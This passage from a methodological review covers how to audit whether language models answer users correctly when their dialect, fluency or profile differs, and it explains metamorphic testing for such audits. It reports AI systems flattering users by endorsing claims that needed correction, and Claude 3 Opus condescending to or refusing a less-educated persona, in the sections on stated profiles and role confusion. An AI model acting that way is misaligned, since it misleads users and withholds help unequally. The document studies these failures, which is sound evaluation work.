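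That misreading is part of the persona effect if the claim is that people who make typing errors get fewer right answers. If the claim is instead that the model infers who is asking and answers accordingly, the auditor has to rule out the misreading as an alternative explanation.

Texts that are supposed to differ only in dialect often differ in other ways. One dataset pairs tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers wrote in standard American English. The crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons, so their versions are also more formal. They were also told to keep swear words, but Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs the original contained more of them than the standard version. If a model reacts to swearing, the effect would therefore look like a reaction to dialect.

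The main control is to write each question at least twice in each persona's style. The auditor can then average the flip rate between same-persona versions over both personas and subtract it from the flip rate between personas, as in the earlier rerun calculation.

An implied profile needs a baseline that compares paraphrases written in the same persona's style, because a baseline from rerunning identical text would count incidental differences in wording as effects of the persona. Suppose 12% of questions flip between A's and B's versions, 4% flip when the auditor reruns the same text, and 11% flip between two versions in the same persona's style. Subtracting the rerun baseline would attribute 8 percentage points to the persona, while subtracting the paraphrase baseline would attribute 1.

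An auditor who wants only the average accuracy gap can use one version of each question per persona, because random differences in wording mostly cancel out over many questions. But the same writer or program should produce the texts for every persona, because otherwise any difference between the writers becomes part of the measured gap.

The auditor also has to check that each version keeps the original question's meaning. Bilingual raters, native speakers of the dialect or another language model can compare the two, and a program can confirm that numbers and dates match. For questions with an answer key, the most relevant check is whether an expert who sees only the reworded question would still give the answer in the key.

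### Thirty-six ways to write the same complaint

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much the paraphrase baseline can matter. Priest had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, and told them to preserve every fact. The styles combined two ages, two education levels, three types of location and three socioeconomic levels. Three systems then decided whether the writer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. The main tests used 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 held-out complaints.

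One of the three systems, Jev, returns a probability for each remedy, which makes small changes visible. Priest measured the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Two texts compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| The same text, with the answer options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two paraphrases in the same persona's style | 0.091 |
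| Two paraphrases in different personas' styles | 0.092 |

The third row shows that nearly all of the difference between the first and last rows comes from paraphrasing. An auditor with only those two rows would conclude that the writer's background has a substantial effect.

Differences between the two rewriting models could still mask a consistent persona effect in that comparison, so Priest also divided up the variation among versions of the same complaint. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for about 1.6% of it, the choice of rewriting model for 47%, and option order and random noise for 12%. Another 39% belonged to particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Most of this 39% is probably accidental wording, but it could include persona effects that only one rewriting model brought out, and one rewrite per style from each model is too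 few to distinguish the two. Priest did this analysis only for Jev, after seeing the main results.

Although the share of variance was small, styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier writers did receive slightly more generous remedies. On the held-out complaints, the largest gap in how often people received money was 0.47 percentage points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83), between the college and high-school styles under GPT-4o-mini. Individual decisions varied more than these averages. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. Some of that is probably randomness between runs, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy for about 3% of identical texts when Priest reran them.

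Priest checked the meaning of the rewrites more thoroughly than most. Two other language models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and looked for changes that could affect the remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the sample and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but they agreed on only 1.8%, so the true rate is uncertain. Removing every flagged text, and the few with altered dollar amounts, hardly changed the instability. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed for 5.0% of pairs before the removal and 4.7% after.

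Priest also deliberately changed the facts, such as by adding a documented bank error. These edits shifted each system's decisions by at least 49 times its largest persona gap, so the small gaps don't mean the systems were ignoring the text. A persona audit could include a similar control by altering some questions so that the right answer changes.

The study measures decisions, but nobody knows which ones were right. The historical rates that Priest gave the two GPT models came from what companies reported doing, not from a ruling on what each customer deserved. A half-point gap in remedies therefore doesn't establish a half-point difference in accuracy.

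GPT-4o-mini labeled 96% of the rewritten texts as coming from a young writer and 92% as coming from someone with a college education, yet its decisions still varied with style. A model can evidently respond to how someone writes without correctly identifying the writer. Auditors who only ask the model to guess the user's background could miss this effect.

### Dialect and right answers

Kearney and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models did worse or showed consistent bias on tasks in African American English, including mathematical and logical reasoning, which have objective answers. Harvey and colleagues also scored correctness in an audit of a working product.

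Researchers testing Amazon's chatbot Rufus used Multi-VALUE, a program that inserts grammatical features documented by linguists, to convert questions that Amazon had suggested or reported for Rufus into five dialects. They asked each version unchanged, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts including the standard American English versions. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect responses to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard American English. Repeated prompts consistently produced the same response, so randomness between runs doesn't explain the difference.

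Much of the problem came from omitting the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). On questions about a specific product, Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108 prompts that contained the verb (6%) and for 25 of 36 otherwise identical prompts that did not (69%). In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering.

Rufus seems to have mistaken the question for a search query, an error it could make without guessing the user's race or nationality. This harms the user as much as an error based on such a guess would, but the remedy is different. Training the system on this grammatical pattern might fix most of the errors, while an instruction to ignore the user's identity probably would not. The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern of errors, because the 144 prompts come from only about six questions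 if each question appeared once in every combination of dialect and formality.

Automatic conversion also changes text more for some dialects than for others. Multi-VALUE includes 76 features that are at least occasionally used in Appalachian English, but only 32 for Chicano English. Many of the Chicano prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. Any difference in results between these two dialects would partly reflect how much the prompts were edited. Harvey and colleagues prefer text from real speakers when it is available, and they advise against using a language model to imitate a dialect because models tend to exaggerate its features.

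### Less fluent English

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied people who write to chatbots in a second language. A language model translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at levels of fluency from "very poor" to "excellent", set separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions. The researchers gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models.

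The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical errors into their responses, but responses to less fluent prompts were worse overall. Each one-level increase in fluency on a single dimension was associated with a rise in quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points. Moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential dimension would therefore correspond to a rise of about 0.4 points, roughly the same as two tenfold increases in model size.

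These scores are a judge model's ratings of quality, which correlated at 0.55 with those of human raters. Zhou and colleagues present them under the heading of correctness, but a request to draft an email or write a story has no single right answer. The results show that less fluent users may get poorer help with writing, but not how often they would get a wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers do cite earlier work in which models performed differently on prompts by native and non-native speakers.

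Fluency is also hard to separate from meaning here. The "content" dimension, which covers relevance and the development of ideas, had one of the strongest effects, and a request with thinner content gives the model less to work with, whatever the quality of the English. Some meaning was probably lost in translation, since people who compared 100 of the translations with the originals rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning. Spelling and punctuation are a cleaner test, and they also had a clear effect. The separate figures for the other dimensions are less reliable. In a comparison of pairs of different requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly lower quality.

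### Real conversations before a fixed question

Kearney and colleagues had every simulated user ask the same questions in identical words and varied only the earlier conversation. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people talked to language models and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They then placed each conversation before the same set of new questions.

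The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. All but the salary questions had yes-or-no answers that should not depend on the user. A doctor checked this for the 102 medical questions. The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes" and "no", which removes the randomness of sampling.

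They then counted the questions on which a model responded significantly differently to two groups. In some domains, more than half of the questions showed such a difference, both between Black and White users and between women and men. If identity had no effect, about 5% would show one by chance.

Kearney and colleagues say they measure consistency, not correctness. But if a yes-or-no question has one right answer for everyone, any difference in the probability of "yes" is also a difference in the probability of a correct answer. Each question with a significant difference is therefore evidence against question-level invariance. The accuracy gap remains unknown, because a group that gets more "yes" answers gets more correct answers when the right answer is yes and fewer when it is no.

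The shifts were mostly small. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. In the other domains, average shifts by gender and ethnicity reached about 0.1 in log-odds in the charts, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations per question, even tiny shifts are statistically significant. For the medical and legal domains, the researchers also chose the questions each model was least certain about, which are the easiest to shift, so the share of affected questions would probably be lower in an ordinary set of questions.

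On average, both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the same rules applied to both. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor about a given symptom. The statistical analysis lets the baseline vary by question but, as described, not the effect of identity, so its intervals are probably too narrow for claims about questions outside the set.

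The design also doesn't show which features of the conversations affected the models' answers. People in different groups talk about different things, and some say outright who they are. The researchers controlled for whether a conversation was open-ended, about values or about something controversial, but not for its exact topic. A conversation about a pension might affect the next answer because it suggests the user's age or because it mentions money.

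### When the history supplies the wrong answer

A user's history can also affect correctness without suggesting a social group. To build PFQABench, Sun and colleagues matched topics from each user's past conversations with related factual questions that could not be answered from that history. They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using four ways of adding the user's history or a summary of it to the prompt. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%.

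These figures are low partly because the test is designed to provoke the error. The questions deliberately resemble the history, and all four prompts tell the model to base its answer on the history or the summary. A model that follows this instruction will often be wrong. The main results don't include accuracy without any history, so the size of the drop is unknown. The nearest substitute is accuracy with a correction method that removes the history's effect on the model's internal state when a classifier detects a likely error. With this method, accuracy rose to between 58.0% and 85.6%.

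Factual accuracy fell for all three models as the researchers included more of the history, which is better evidence that the history itself reduces accuracy. PFQABench doesn't compare social groups, but it suggests how two users could get different answers to the same question. The user whose earlier conversations resemble the question is at greater risk of a wrong answer, at least when the assistant treats those conversations as a source.

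Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning, with small models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students of personalized teachers scored on average 10.5% lower on a final question. But the ordinary teacher had to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teacher had to answer concisely. Shorter explanations alone might have produced the lower scores.

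### Users who ask for different things along the way

In Deng, Li and colleagues' *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the profile emerges over a whole conversation. A language model plays the user according to a description that the assistant never sees. In the coding part, 20 assistants worked on 100 hard programming problems with six such users and a neutral one. For each problem, an assistant's seven conversations all began with the same request and first reply. The users then asked for what they wanted, and at the end the researchers ran the program against a set of tests.

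| Simulated user | What the user tends to ask for | Programs that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed typed professional | Documentation, explicit types, modular code | 81.4 |
| Performance-focused student | Custom code, comparisons of speed | 85.9 |
| Plain-language technologist | Simple code, accessible explanations | 88.4 |
| Deadline-driven technologist | Readable code that is ready to use | 88.4 |
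| Neutral | No assigned preferences | 88.5 |
| Examples-first learner | Worked examples, supportive wording | 89.5 |
| Examples-first minimalist | Brief explanations, no comments in the code | 89.5 |

Correctness differs by 8.1 points between the best and worst users. With about 2,000 conversations per user, randomness between runs would produce a range of at most about 2 points, so the effect is real on these problems. It is probably smaller on others, because Deng and colleagues picked 54 of the 100 problems for having shown a change in the program's correctness with a persona in earlier runs. They say that the results do not estimate how common such changes are.

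The transcripts suggest why the professional does worst. In one conversation, the user asked for typed helper functions and documentation, and the assistant left out an argument while reorganizing a working program. In another, the same persona questioned the reasoning behind a solution, which exposed a counting error that the assistant then corrected. Extra requests like these can lead the assistant to break a program or repair it. An audit that puts the same question to every persona would not detect this effect. The experiment also does not show that the assistant would do worse for a professional who made no extra requests.

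In mathematics, the average scores for the seven simulated students differed by only 1.6 points over 205 problems. Chance alone could account for up to about 1.1 points of that. The opening messages also differed here, because each student began in character. GPT-5.5 solved 25 of the 29 proof problems (86.2%) with one student and 20 (69.0%) with another. Even if it solved every one of those 20 with the first student too, a difference of five problems is too small to be significant in McNemar's exact test.

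Large gaps between particular pairs of users need similar caution in the coding results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 93% of the problems with the examples-first learner and 76% with the professional. If its results differed between the two users on a quarter of the problems, the 17-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors. But 20 assistants with seven users each make 420 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 3.9 standard errors. The professional's lower average across all 20 assistants is stronger evidence than any one of these pairs.

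### Comparison with stated profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested stated and implied profiles in the same experiment. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular synthetic user. A judge model recorded "inappropriate agreement" when a response endorsed a claim that needed correction or qualification. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed with the material placed before the message.

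| Material before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in the user's character | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long science and math conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation in character, with no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long science and math conversation, with no profile | −1.5 |

A short statement about the user had a much larger effect than a long conversation that implied a profile. But compared with an unrelated conversation of the same length, which is the fairest baseline, the implied profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 to 4 points, roughly half as much as the stated profile did. The conversation's effect also appeared when it came from a different persona, while stating another person's profile changed little. The models may therefore have been responding more to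 a personal, social style of conversation than to the particular user it described.

The stated profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effects of implied profiles are less consistent in direction. In Kearney and colleagues' experiment, groups that got more favorable answers from Llama 3 also tended to get them from Qwen3 on medical and political questions, but the relationship was reversed on legal questions. When Priest rewrote every complaint in one standard style, GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps nearly disappeared, while two of Jev's gaps changed direction.

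Writing style shifted average decisions by less than half a point in Priest's main test, whereas biographies lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by as much as 26 points. The two studies used different models and measured different outcomes, so the contrast is only suggestive. Rufus's failures when the text lacked the verb "is" show that implied profiles can also have very large effects. But those failures came from a particular feature of the text and may not extend to everything the same person writes.

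None of these studies asked the same questions, with known answers, under both stated and implied versions of one profile. An auditor could do so by writing each question in standard English and in dialect, with and without a stated background. With several paraphrases in each of these four conditions, the results would show whether a biography like Jimmy's lowers accuracy because of what he says about his schooling, because of how he says it, or only when the two are combined.

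## Metamorphic testing: checking that answers stay the same without an answer key

Auditors can calculate an accuracy gap only on questions with an answer key, and most questions people ask chatbots have none. Software testers have long had the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. An oracle is any way to tell whether an output is right, and many programs have no practical one. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for an oracle by checking how a program's outputs relate to each other.

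### From sines to user profiles

Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 1 and 0.8402 for the sine of π − 1. A tester without a table of sines can't tell which value is right. But sin x equals sin(π − x) for every x, so at least one value is wrong. The tester can repeat the check with any number of values of x. Passing it proves little, though, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass.

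Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication: if a given relation holds between the inputs, a corresponding relation must hold between the outputs. For personas, if two prompts contain the same question and differ only in the user's profile, the answers must agree in substance, though the model may use simpler words for a child. If the question has one right answer for everyone and the two answers disagree in substance, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

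Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in 1998 in *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers normally learn little from tests that reveal no error, so the paper proposed using metamorphic relations to create new tests from them. Cho and colleagues searched for papers that applied the method to systems working with natural language, excluding those concerned only with fairness. They found none published before 2018 and 44 by mid-2024.

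CheckList (Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh, 2020) made such checks part of a general routine for testing language models, with three types of test. Minimum functionality tests use simple examples with known answers. Invariance tests change the input in a way that should not change the prediction, and directional expectation tests change it in a way that should shift the prediction in a known direction. Invariance and directional tests both check metamorphic relations, and a persona audit is an invariance test. A question such as "Do I have to register for the draft?" needs a directional test instead, because the right answer is different for an American man and an American woman.

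### Building a test

A single test takes five steps.

1. The auditor chooses a source prompt, such as "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bathroom?"
2. They write a follow-up prompt by adding "I am a retired bus driver" and leaving the question untouched.
3. They state the relation in advance. Here the two answers must agree on whether mixing is safe, while length and tone may differ.
4. They run both prompts and compare the verdicts.
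5. If the model warns one user about chlorine gas and tells the other to go ahead, they record a violation. A refusal to only one of the users is a violation too.

*LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that automates metamorphic testing for language models. For each test, it stores the inputs, the outputs, whether the relation held, and whether the pair of prompts met the relation's requirements. The requirements check is needed because a violation is meaningless if the follow-up prompt is faulty. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a program meant to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" turned "capital" into "apitpul". They reviewed 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was follow-up prompts that changed the meaning too much or too little. A stated profile mostly avoids this problem because the text of the question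 stays the same.

### Which relations suit a test of correctness

Studies of fairness use a handful of standard changes to a person's attributes. Applied to the user, they look like this.

| Relation | Source profile | Follow-up profile |
|---|---|---|
| Add | None | "I am a nurse" |
| Remove | "I am a nurse" | None |
| Substitute | "I am a nurse" | "I am a farmer" |
| Negate | "I am a nurse" | "I am not a nurse" |
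| Combine | "I am a nurse" | "I am an elderly Hindu nurse" |

All five are valid tests of correctness if the right answer is the same for both profiles. Combining attributes makes this harder to guarantee, because each added attribute could change the right answer. For example, "elderly" can matter to a question about medicines even if "Hindu" and "nurse" do not. Removing an attribute produces the same two prompts as adding it, so an auditor who counts both counts the same evidence twice. Negation is the least natural of the five, since people seldom say what they are not, and a model may react to the odd wording.

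The test must also change only the user's profile. Many published metamorphic relations attach the attribute to the person the question is about, which changes the question. For example, *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2025) compares a request for a software engineer's job description with the same request for a software engineer of Hispanic descent. A difference between the two responses may well reveal a stereotype, but it doesn't show how the model treats Hispanic users.

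An audit also needs control pairs for which the answer should change, like Priest's altered complaints. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven relations that preserve a problem's meaning and one that alters it. If the comparison finds no changed answers even in the altered pairs, either the model is ignoring the change or the comparison can't detect a difference.

### Three studies from 2025

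*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models, and the rest use language models to help write the tests. The survey treats fairness and factual errors as separate applications, and an audit of correctness across personas falls between them. Its section on fairness mostly covers social bias. One exception involves programs that assign diagnostic codes to clinical notes, a task with right answers. Removing or changing demographic details could make the predictions worse, but these details describe the patient rather than the program's user.

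Three fairness studies from 2025 show what violation rates usually measure.

| Study | Relations | Tests | What had to stay the same | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 17 | 4,700 source prompts | Sentiment and tone | For LLaMA 3, about 1,500 to 2,500 per relation on tone and mostly under 500 on sentiment |
| *GenFair* | 8 | 7,000 source prompts | Tone | 73% for GPT-4, 69% for LLaMA 3 |
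| *Meta-Fair* | 14 | 3,350 pairs, each run on 11 models | Mostly a judge model's verdict on bias | 29% |

None of them measured correctness. Reddy and colleagues used one classifier to label each response as positive or negative and another to label its tone as happy, sad, angry, fearful or surprised. Their prompts came from templates such as "How do you balance your [occupation], [religion], and [marital status] in your daily life?" These questions have no right answer, and they address the model as if it had the attributes. In one violation, GPT-4 described how a Hispanic, widowed lawyer might see life, but when the lawyer became an artist, it replied that it was an AI without personal experiences. The two responses differ in whether the model plays along, so an auditor can't use them to judge how accurately it answers lawyers and artists.

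For LLaMA 3, the relation with the most tone violations only reordered the demographic details in the sentence, changing "a 30-year-old African American software engineer" to "an African American software engineer, 30 years old". The attributes themselves stayed the same. If reordering the words changes the tone label as often as changing the person's attributes does, most of the violations probably come from sensitivity to wording.

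Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, generated more varied prompts and reported the fault detection rate, which is the share of pairs that broke a relation. They present their higher rate as a strength, since prompts from fixed templates reached only 54% for GPT-4 and 51% for LLaMA 3. But an invalid relation also raises the rate. In their worked example, a beginner engineer who wants career guidance becomes a senior engineer, who should get different advice. In an example of another relation, a male nurse who "is recognized" for his care becomes a female nurse who "is not recognized", so the news itself turns from good to bad. If five tones were equally common, two tone labels picked at random would differ 80% of the time, so a rate of 73% is not far from what two unrelated responses would produce.

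Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Fair*, checked their violations more carefully. Llama 3.3 70B judged ten of the relations, reading either both prompts and both responses or the follow-up alone, and fixed rules decided the other four. Two people then reviewed 670 of the flagged tests and confirmed bias in 80% of them. The reported precision of 92% is higher because it excludes 86 tests that the reviewers ruled invalid.

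One of the 14 relations describes the user. The model is asked the same question twice, once directly and once with a note that the asker is, for example, agender. Only 7% of these pairs counted as biased, compared with 85% for a relation in which the model completed sentences about different groups. For the user relation, the rate was 25% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. An earlier criterion for this relation required the two responses to be identical, and it flagged every pair in these data. Romero-Arjona and colleagues suggest that the relation doesn't provoke models enough to reveal bias. Models may also react less to who is asking than to whom the question is about.

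A separate experiment ran 134 newly generated tests ten times each on every model. The verdicts varied more for small models and open-ended questions. But every repetition of a test compared the same two different prompts, never a prompt with itself, so the study can't show how much of the 7% would have appeared without any change of user.

### A consistently wrong model passes

The metamorphic relation holds even if a model gives every user the same wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues note this weakness in methods that look for made-up facts by rephrasing a question, since a model can confidently repeat the same false claim in response to every version of the question.

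Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying 36 relations to questions that had an answer key. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The relations covered changes such as paraphrases and typing errors, not user profiles.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the 561,267 tests. This 37% consisted of 10% of all tests, where the relation failed, and 27%, where it held, so the method missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers. Some of these may have been acceptable answers that the automatic comparison failed to recognize, especially in a task that asked how two names in a text were related.

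This limit is less serious for a persona audit than it looks, because a model that gives every user the same false answer is invariant and should pass a test of invariance. Passing does not show that the answers are accurate, or even that the model answers at all, since refusing every user also satisfies the relation.

*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) excludes consistently wrong answers by applying its metamorphic relations only to exam questions that the model has already answered correctly. In a persona audit, this selection would bias the comparison against the follow-up persona. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whoever asks. It will get about 10% of the selected questions wrong under the follow-up persona, which looks like a 10-point drop even though the persona has no effect. An auditor who selects questions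 this way should rerun the source prompt on the selected questions and compare the follow-up with that second run.

### A model that answers at random fails

Violations can also occur when the persona has no effect. The same model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the persona, so two independent runs differ in correctness on 18% of questions on average, as calculated earlier. The violation rate, like the flip rate, should therefore be compared with the rate at which reruns of the same prompt differ in correctness.

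The comparison with reruns becomes a statistical test if the auditor asks each question twice under persona A and twice under persona B. On a yes-or-no question, four matching answers give no evidence of a persona effect. Neither does a three-to-one split, because the odd answer differs from the other answer under its own persona as well as from both answers under the other persona. The test therefore uses only the questions whose answers split two against two. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and only one of these puts both of A's answers in one pair and both of B's in the other. If the persona has no effect, about a third of the two-against-two splits should divide the answers by persona. A share well above a third is evidence that the persona matters.

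With 1,000 questions and the 90% model, about 49 questions split evenly, and about 16 of those follow the persona. If the model instead always answers 20 of the questions correctly for A and incorrectly for B, and the rest are as before, the violation rate is 19.6% between personas and 17.6% between reruns. These rates are similar, but about 68 questions now split evenly, and about 36 of those follow the persona, compared with the 23 expected by chance. An invariant model would produce a result this lopsided in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

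For questions with more than two possible answers, the auditor can randomly reassign each question's four answers to the two personas, recalculate the difference between the violation rate and the average rerun rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Neither version of the test needs an answer key, but neither shows which persona gets the better answers.

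Reddy and colleagues, like Srinivasan and Abdel, describe a different remedy. They generate one response per prompt with settings that remove randomness, although both papers also list a temperature of 0.7, which would not remove it. A fixed response makes the violation rate repeatable, but small changes in wording can still alter it, as reordering the attributes did for LLaMA 3. Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 failed tests and found that only 28% failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in more than half. Because they did not rerun the tests that had passed, these figures measure how stable the violations were, but not how many would have occurred if the prompt had stayed the same.

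### What the method adds to a comparison of accuracy

Metamorphic testing adds little if the auditor already has a full answer key. In 11% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the relation failed even though the source answer was correct. They count these failures as faults that testing with labeled data would miss. It would miss them because the labels applied only to the source prompt. In a persona audit, the same key applies to both prompts, so comparing accuracy finds these errors too. Metamorphic testing then adds only a measure of how often the model gives two users different wrong answers.

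Even without an answer key, the violation rate limits how large the accuracy gap between personas can be. Every flip, where the model is right under only one persona, is a violation, but so is a pair of different wrong answers. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the violation rate, and the accuracy gap can't exceed the flip rate. If 2% of pairs violate the relation, the gap on the tested questions is at most 2 points. The violation rate also sets a minimum for how often the model fails to give the right answer. Each violated pair contains at least one wrong answer or refusal, so a violation rate of 12% means that the model fails at least 6% of the time, averaged over the two personas. Both limits require a single right answer for each question and a reliable way to compare answers.

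The method is most useful for deciding which answers an expert should grade. Pairs of answers that agree are either both right or both wrong, so they add nothing to the accuracy gap. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 real questions without a key, and 600 pairs of answers disagree. An expert who doesn't know which answer went to which persona grades only those 600, and finds that persona A's answer is right in 340, persona B's in 220 and neither in 40. The accuracy gap is (340 − 220) / 10,000, or 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.7. Cho and colleagues similarly recommend using the automatic test to pick out suspicious inputs and having people establish the right answers. The expert can also set aside any question whose right answer depends on the user, which an automatic comparison would count as a violation.

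## Whether simulated personas stand in for real people

An audit can precisely measure the accuracy gap between two simulated users and still reveal little about real users. The model may ignore the persona or adopt it as its own identity. The persona may also change more than the trait the auditor wants to study, or it may poorly represent the people it names. How much poor representation matters depends on whether the simulated user only asks a question or carries on a conversation. The other problems matter in every audit.

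### Whose identity is it?

Vijjini and colleagues tested for the first problem before choosing the system prompt for their audit. They gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that stated the user's identity, then asked questions such as "What is my religion?" and "What is your political affiliation?" The imprinting rate is how often the model correctly named the user's identity, and the leakage rate is how often it gave that identity as its own. The table shows six of the 14 prompts they tried.

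| System prompt | Imprinting (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "In your responses, remember that I identify as {identity}. Let this guide your answer." | 53.8 | 96.2 |
| "My identity is {identity}." | 69.2 | 92.3 |
| "I am {identity}. Answer the questions strictly according to my identity." | 100.0 | 88.5 |
| "I am {identity}." | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| "I am {identity}. You are a helpful assistant." | 76.9 | 3.8 |
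| "You are a helpful assistant. I am {identity}." | 92.3 | 0.0 |

Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to "I am {identity}." cut leakage from 76.9% to 3.8% or zero, depending on the order of the two sentences. The role probably helps because system prompts usually describe the model, so a bare "I am a senior citizen" there is ambiguous. Three other prompts that included the role still leaked between 23.1% and 76.9% of the time, but they also told the model to consider or follow the user's identity when answering. In the third row, the model always identified the user correctly but usually claimed the same identity for itself, so an auditor needs both rates.

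The zero in the last row is uncertain because it probably comes from only 26 or 52 answers, since nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26 or 1/52. No leaks in 26 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and no leaks in 52 with up to about 6%. The check also covered only GPT-3.5. When Vijjini and colleagues used the best-performing prompt with Llama 2 70B, they found that bias against sexuality groups often arose because the model took the user's identity as its own, so auditors should repeat the check on every model they test.

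The choice of prompt hardly changed how much accuracy varied between identities. Across seven prompts, the standard deviation of MMLU accuracy ranged from 1.07 to 1.45 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.51 to 1.97 for a version of Mistral 7B. The prompt that leaked most in GPT-3.5 produced the smallest spread in both models. Vijjini and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the bias does not depend on a particular prompt. But as noted earlier, chance could account for much of a spread this size, and variation due to chance would also be about the same under every prompt.

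A high imprinting rate shows that the model can repeat the user's identity when asked, not that the identity affects its answer to a chemistry question. Conversely, in Priest's study of complaints, GPT-4o-mini misjudged most writers' backgrounds, yet its decisions still varied with their writing style.

### When Claude answers as the villager

Role confusion can look exactly like unequal treatment in the results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used first-person user biographies and a system prompt that never told the model it was an assistant. The closest wording in the table above, "I am {identity}.", leaked 77% of the time in GPT-3.5.

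Claude 3 Opus often replied in the user's own voice. Asked which group of animals shares the amniotic egg as an ancestral trait, Claude answered in a thick country dialect that its schooling had covered more practical things. It said its expertise was in car repair and whittling, which are the hobbies of Jimmy, the less educated user persona. Claude was playing Jimmy, and a convincing Jimmy wouldn't know the answer. An audit would record the same missing answer if Claude had instead decided that Jimmy could not handle the biology.

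Another refusal differed in that Claude treated the Russian villager as the person asking and still withheld the answer. When his question was about ovulation, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and old cars, and suggested another subject.

Pronouns help to distinguish mockery of the user from role confusion, in which the model writes as if it were the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues print seven randomly selected examples of condescending or mocking replies. In three, Claude refers to "my" or "our" village or schooling, which points to role confusion. In another, it addresses the user by name. The other three only imitate the user's English, so either explanation is possible. The published share of condescending replies therefore includes both cases, and readers can't separate them.

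A more direct test adds "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt in every condition, including the control, and reruns the audit. If the gap shrinks by more than chance would explain, role confusion caused part of it, and a product whose system prompt already gives the model a role may not have the problem.

### What else the persona changes

Even if the model understands who is asking, the two biographies being compared may differ in more than the intended trait. The Harvard neuroscientist's biography is 67 words long, while Jimmy's is about 110. Hers mentions neuroscience, physics and encouraging students to pursue science, while his is about fishing, hunting and engines. Half of the audit consisted of science exam questions, which would fit her biography better if the model treated it as the topic of the conversation. Claude's remark about the villager's interests suggests that it treated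 the biography this way at least some of the time, though the hobbies may only have been an excuse to refuse.

Names have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a further experiment, Vijjini and colleagues used identities such as "Ahmed from Egypt" and "Esmeralda from Mexico", but "Ahmed" suggests a man and probably a Muslim as well as an Egyptian. Names can also suggest class or generation, so two names chosen to differ in ethnicity may differ in those too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues drew names at random from lists of each country's most common names, which avoids odd choices but doesn't match the names by class. Using many names per group helps only if their other associations vary. If every name on one list sounds working-class, adding more won't separate class from ethnicity.

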